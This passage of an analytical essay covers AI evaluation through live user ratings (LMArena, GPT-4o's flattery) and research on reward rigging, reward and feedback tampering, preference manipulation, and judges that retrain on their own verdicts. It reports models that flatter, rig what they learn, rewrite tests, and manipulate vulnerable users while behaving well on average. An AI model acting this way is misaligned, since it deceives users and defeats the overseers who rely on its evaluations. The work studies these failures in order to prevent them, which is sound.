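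A retired model can't gain in this way, because it receives no new votes. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When they retired D before the second kind became common, its rating still reflected its early defeats, and it ranked lower than it would have with continued voting. The order of the remaining models changed too. So an evaluator that updates every day can still contain outdated ratings. On the real site, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

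### Pleasing the voters and choosing the results

Companies can influence the results of an evaluator built on user ratings by changing the model's answers to suit the raters, or by choosing which results count. In the GPT-4o case, training on user ratings changed the model's answers. When a company tests several identical models, whose scores differ only by chance, and publishes the highest score, it changes the published result but not the answers. A company can also do both.

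In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it gave longer answers full of emojis, while the version Meta released to the public was more concise. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Meta had tailored the experimental version's answers to voters, and the resulting score then appeared to apply to the public version.

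| Case | What the company influenced | Would fresh votes correct the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's April update | The answers, through a reward based on ratings | No, if users go on preferring flattery |
| The best score from identical models | Which result counts | Yes |
| The most popular of several different variants | Which result counts, and so which answers users receive | Only the part due to luck |
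| Llama 4 Maverick's experimental version | The answers, and which version represented the product | Only if voters judged the released version |

More votes are therefore a good remedy for selective publication, but not for a model that has learned to please voters. For the second problem, developers need an evaluator that doesn't share the voters' weaknesses, such as a fixed test for flattery or an expert who checks the facts.

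### Arena's later rules

In July 2025, after the criticism, Arena strengthened its filters for repeated requests and for users who try to find out which model they are talking to. It also gave less weight to pairings that occur often, which reduces the effect of showing some models more than others. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, to protect against careless or dishonest voters.

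That month, Arena introduced a label that addressed selection more directly. When a company releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena had originally proposed this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, include neither measure. Companies may still test several variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. If a company wants a score before the public release, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, which should prevent another case like Maverick's. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models.

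Private selection may soon become much faster. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of its users' votes that can rank a new model in under an hour. For models released after AutoEval's training data ended, Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's ranking and the voters'. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models from a large pool.

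That correlation was measured on models that nobody had selected for a high AutoEval score. With enough candidates, a company would start picking ones that the reward model overrates, as in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. Human votes later replace the automatic score on the leaderboard and would expose many of these errors, but they wouldn't reveal a better candidate that the company had already discarded. Arena describes human preferences as "a moving target", so the reward model needs regular retraining.

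### Requests that no list foresaw

The best argument for live ratings is that they cover what people ask. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 votes from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's requests were unlike any from an earlier day, and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks, so a test written in advance could not have covered most of them.

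Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A company with last month's data therefore has some advantage, but much less than it would get from the answers to a public test. Live requests also reflect changes in use automatically. A list that copied the mix of languages in April 2023 would have had far too much English by 2025.

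GPT-4o's users also reported its flattery within days, after OpenAI's offline tests had missed it. This is evidence for live feedback, though the A/B test had also used live feedback and had favored the update. The difference may be that the A/B test counted clicks and return visits, while users complained in words. A thumbs-up on one pleasant answer can't also report that the model flatters everyone.

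Even so, live requests don't cover everything. Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and when the paper appeared the site limited requests to 12,000 characters. One set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models handle long and consequential work. This conclusion is too broad, since voters can often tell whether a program runs or a letter has the right tone. It is more convincing for questions of fact, which people often ask because they don't know the answer.

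Arena has started to fill some of these gaps with other measures. According to its *Product Changelog*, it added a ranking for factual accuracy in July 2026 and, in October, an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceive users about having completed a task. A factual check might catch a model that agrees with a false claim, but it would do little to catch one that calls a soggy cereal cafe a promising idea.

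## When the system being judged can shape what the evaluator learns

When users rate a chatbot's answers and developers train it on those ratings, its answers partly determine the evidence about what users want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a general version of this problem, in which an agent has to learn what counts as success while already trying to succeed. If its actions affect what it learns, the agent may be able to change the standard more easily than meet it.

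### A child asks a parent about a career

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent gives a definite answer and the child accepts it. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 after learning that banking is right, but only 1 after learning that medicine is.

The child uses a *reward-learning process*, a rule that turns experience into beliefs about the goal. For each complete history $h$ of actions and observations, the rule assigns a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to every candidate reward function $R$. If the child hears "banker" from either parent, the banker reward gets probability 1.

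Whether the child can take advantage of this rule depends on what it believes the parents will say:

| The child's beliefs | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| The two answers are like separate coin tosses | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
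| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world. There has to be some way of assigning rewards to possible worlds $\mu$, whatever the agent does, so that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's actions may help it discover which world it is in, but they can't change which reward is right in that world. If the parents agree, the banker reward is right in the world where both say "banker", and the doctor reward is right in the other. Asking either parent reveals which world the agent is in.

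If the answers are independent, no such assignment exists. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of the banker reward without knowing what its father would have said, so the banker reward must be right in this world. The same reasoning applied to the father implies that the doctor reward is right, which is a contradiction. The reward the child learns in this world therefore depends on which parent it asks.

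Still, the child can't expect to gain from that choice, because each parent is equally likely to say "banker". The process is *unriggable*, meaning that no way of acting changes the expected result of learning. If $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, the average reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every $\pi$, and so must the average from any later point in the history. With independent answers, it is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward, whichever parent the child asks. But if the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can pick its own reward, and 10 is better than 1. Asking no longer teaches it anything.

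### How an unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues' chess example shows why unriggability isn't enough. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays. On heads, it plays white and is rewarded if white wins. On tails, it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards but not the sides. The chance of a reward for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the average reward function stays the same and the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

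Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of possible worlds, that leads to the same behaviour. With independent parents, the construction gives these rewards:

$$\text{both say "banker": } \tfrac32 R_B-\tfrac12 R_D \qquad\quad \text{they disagree: } \tfrac12 R_B+\tfrac12 R_D$$

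where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker and doctor rewards. After the mother says "banker", the child considers these two cases equally likely, and their average is exactly $R_B$, as in the original process.

The construction matches the averages, but no parent had in mind a reward that deducts points for success as a doctor. The theorem also implies that the chess agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart that makes the same swap. So an uninfluenceable process protects people only if it assigns each world the rewards they want.

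### Accepting a loss under every reward

An agent with a riggable process may even pay to change its goal. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking the mother now costs 1 point under either reward:

| | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is one point better than asking the mother, whichever career is right. But the child compares the 9 points it will get after its mother says "banker" with the 1 point it will get after its father says "doctor", so it asks the mother.

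An agent following the best strategy for an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward. For any riggable process, we can replace the candidate rewards, without changing the process's structure, so that the best strategy leads to such a loss. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with one set of rewards and fail badly with another.

### The envelope and the gridworld

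Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent pursue the goal that it would have learned under some default behaviour. They illustrate this with a goal in an envelope. If we tell an agent to pursue whatever goal somebody will have written in the envelope an hour from now, it can write an easy one itself. If we tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing a note. In symbols, with $\pi_0$ as the default behaviour,

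$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid \pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The right-hand side depends on the world and the default, but not on what the agent does.

They tested this on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two squares away. The default behaviour is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The ordinary agent gives both rewards equal weight until it meets a parent, then adopts that parent's answer.

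| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
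| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer "doctor" would lower its expected reward, so it stays officially undecided and takes the money.

The comparison somewhat favours the counterfactual agent, because its default behaviour also defines the correct answer. If the father had been the better guide, the same agent would still have followed the wrong parent. The designers have to pick a good default, and the agent has to be able to work out what would have happened under it.

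### What a fixed list prevents

A fixed list is uninfluenceable in this sense. It assigns probability 1 to the same reward function after every history, so the policy's actions cannot change the evaluator's standard. A frozen reward model is also uninfluenceable during a training run, though it may have learned from answers by an earlier version of the same policy.

The grading may still be easy to exploit. A coding assistant that returns the ten expected outputs without doing the computation gets full marks and leaves the list unchanged. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this gaming the reward function, and distinguish it from tampering with the process that produces the reward. Tampering would include the assistant rewriting the test file, or a self-driving car using a fault in its satellite receiver to appear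 to have arrived. A fixed list prevents only *feedback tampering*, where the agent influences how people train or update its reward function. To prevent the other kinds, developers also have to keep the test file and the grader's inputs out of the agent's reach.

Everitt and colleagues' example of feedback tampering is a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly awards points for rocks and deducts them for diamonds. Passing the user corrects the function, but the agent can also avoid the user or change the settings itself. An agent that simply maximises its reward makes both objects worth a point and collects everything.

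One repair is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from future changes. The result depends on whether the agent considers how a correction would change its later actions. If it does, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. If it plans as though a correction would not affect its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

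Another design treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants. This agent goes to the user straight away, and it gains nothing from forging feedback, because forged feedback isn't informative. However, its designers have to specify in advance how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if they get that wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent seeking evidence might interrogate the user by force. They derive all these behaviours for ideal agents and assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

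Counterfactual learning has a more serious drawback for evaluators that are supposed to improve. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that learns this way may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default behaviour. For example, GPT-4.1 added a criterion against irrelevant code only because it had seen such code in DR Tulu's answers. An evaluator restricted to what it would have learned without those answers would have missed the fault. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Correction from feedback, which repairs the lists in Truong and colleagues' model, therefore always carries some risk of rigging.

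### People whose preferences change

Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended task is fixed and that tampered feedback misrepresents it. But if the AI has changed what the person wants, feedback can be sincere and still result from the AI's influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to this case. In its model, an action can change the person's state of mind $\theta$, and each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

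Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he scores it −100, but he becomes a believer and scores the next one +100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores at the time he gives them:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the AI's action. After two theories, his scores add up to zero. After three they add up to 100, so over any longer period the best strategy is to convert him.

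Freezing Bob's first preferences would protect him if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI will keep him one, and will win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again at intervals might not help, because if he is still a believer, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories. Judging everything that happened by his final preferences is no safer, because a single theory is then enough to make his conversion the best outcome. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles this last approach, because raters judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

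Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and all have flaws. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing. One of their own proposals permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and at each step. This allows some influence, but someone still has to choose what to measure the shift against. For a teaching system, the comparison might be with a human tutor.

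Chatbots seem to change people's preferences. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Over three weeks with a flattering chatbot, people became nearly as likely to turn to it for personal advice as to close friends and family. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

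*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found a similar shift after a month of daily use. Among people assigned to have personal conversations with an AI, the share who preferred to discuss personal issues with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, a significantly larger drop than among people assigned to other topics.

Preferences can also weaken over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people at first found a chatbot that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it, but the gap shrank over time. A reward model trained on first impressions would overvalue relationship-seeking.

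None of these studies used the changed preferences in a new round of training, so it is an inference that people used to flattery will give ratings that produce a more flattering chatbot. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) comes closer, but with simulated users. Its models reliably learned to manipulate users for good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

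### Influence without planning

Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that takes the learning process into account when it chooses its actions, though it needn't reason about that process explicitly. Their gridworld agents learned by trial and error, using Q-learning. Because each episode included both the question and the reward that followed, training could credit the question with that reward.

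Language-model training often gives the policy no direct training signal to steer its evaluator. If developers update the reward model only between rounds of training, the policy isn't rewarded for how its answers will affect the next version.

Selection can lead agents to act for later rewards even when they are trained to care only about the present one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a simple game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next move. When trained to care only about the present move, ordinary learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often spread, because agents that had recently cooperated were scoring better. Q-learning sometimes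 produced this unintended cooperation without any selection, and in three of five runs it settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices change its readers' interests. Selection made its predictions more accurate but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster. Part of the improvement may have come from readers becoming easier to predict. A company that tries several chatbots on its users and keeps the one that brings them back most often is selecting in a similar way. Such a company could plausibly end up with a chatbot that changes users' habits without ever having trained one to do so, though this is my inference and not a finding.

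### A model's own answers as training data

Retraining can also distort an evaluator even without this kind of selection. Reward models often learn from comparisons between the policy's own answers, which record which answer was preferred but not why. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee trained a small model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI", even where it was irrelevant, while its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the rankings.

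When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one *without* "AI" higher 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the one *with* "AI" 76.9% of the time. After the policy was trained against this reward model, the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. This didn't require the policy to plan the change or detect that it was in training.

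Not all of that rise came from the distorted reward model. Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with four independent reward models, none of which favoured the word, and mentions still increased because the answers containing it really were better. To isolate the evaluator's effect, they used the distorted preference data to train two other models whose better answers were no more likely to mention the word. Mentions rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so the evaluator did increase mentions, but by much less than the original rise.

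Repeated retraining eventually reduced the problem. In each round, Hahm and colleagues gathered new comparisons from the best policy, retrained the reward model and started again from the original policy. By the fifth round, the habit of mentioning "AI" grew much more slowly, because nearly all the new answers had it and comparisons between them no longer rewarded it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly. If developers continued from the latest policy instead, so few answers might omit "AI" that comparisons couldn't discourage the habit, though the experiment didn't test this.

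The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and the habit, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The result also differs from rigging, in which an agent steers its evaluator toward a goal that is easier to achieve. Here, the evaluator picked up whatever happened to accompany good answers. Successive rounds could still move the standard toward what the policy already does well, but that is an inference.

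### Judges that retrain on their own verdicts

A judge in a self-improving system may have no outside teacher. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated driving, where a learned judge helps train each new policy and decides whether to keep it. They retrained one version of the judge on correct scores and another on its own preferences, then compared the improvement each judge reported with the true change in the policy's performance in Boston, a city the system never trained on.

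In the first round, the judge retrained on its own preferences overstated the improvement by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for the judge retrained on correct scores. The judge retrained on its own preferences also replaced a policy with a worse one in all three runs, which the other judge never did. Some of the overstatement had nothing to do with the judge's learning, since even by correct scores, the new policies compared better with the old ones on the scenes the system used for its own evaluation than in Boston. Boston's unfamiliarity wasn't the only cause, because 44 of the 45 new policies also did worse than the old ones on unseen drives from the training cities.

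The same researchers tested a judge of whether a simulated robot arm had placed an object correctly. In one run, the judge retrained on a batch it had labelled as free of failures, and then could not recognise the next policy's failures. This was unusual. Freezing the judge from the start would have changed only seven of the 114 decisions compared, and no run would have kept a different policy. So a judge that learns from its own verdicts can stop recognising a whole kind of error, but learning this way often makes little difference.

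*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when developers repair an evaluator during training, the policy adapts to the repair and may only redirect or hide the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore let a separate judge, whose data and schedule are hidden from the system, decide which policies to keep. When they tested the judge on driving policies that they already knew had improved or declined, it accepted 11 of 12 improvements and none of 59 declines. They could build such a judge because their simulator calculates a driving score by fixed rules. To judge a chatbot for flattery or bad advice, developers would need people whom it hasn't already influenced.
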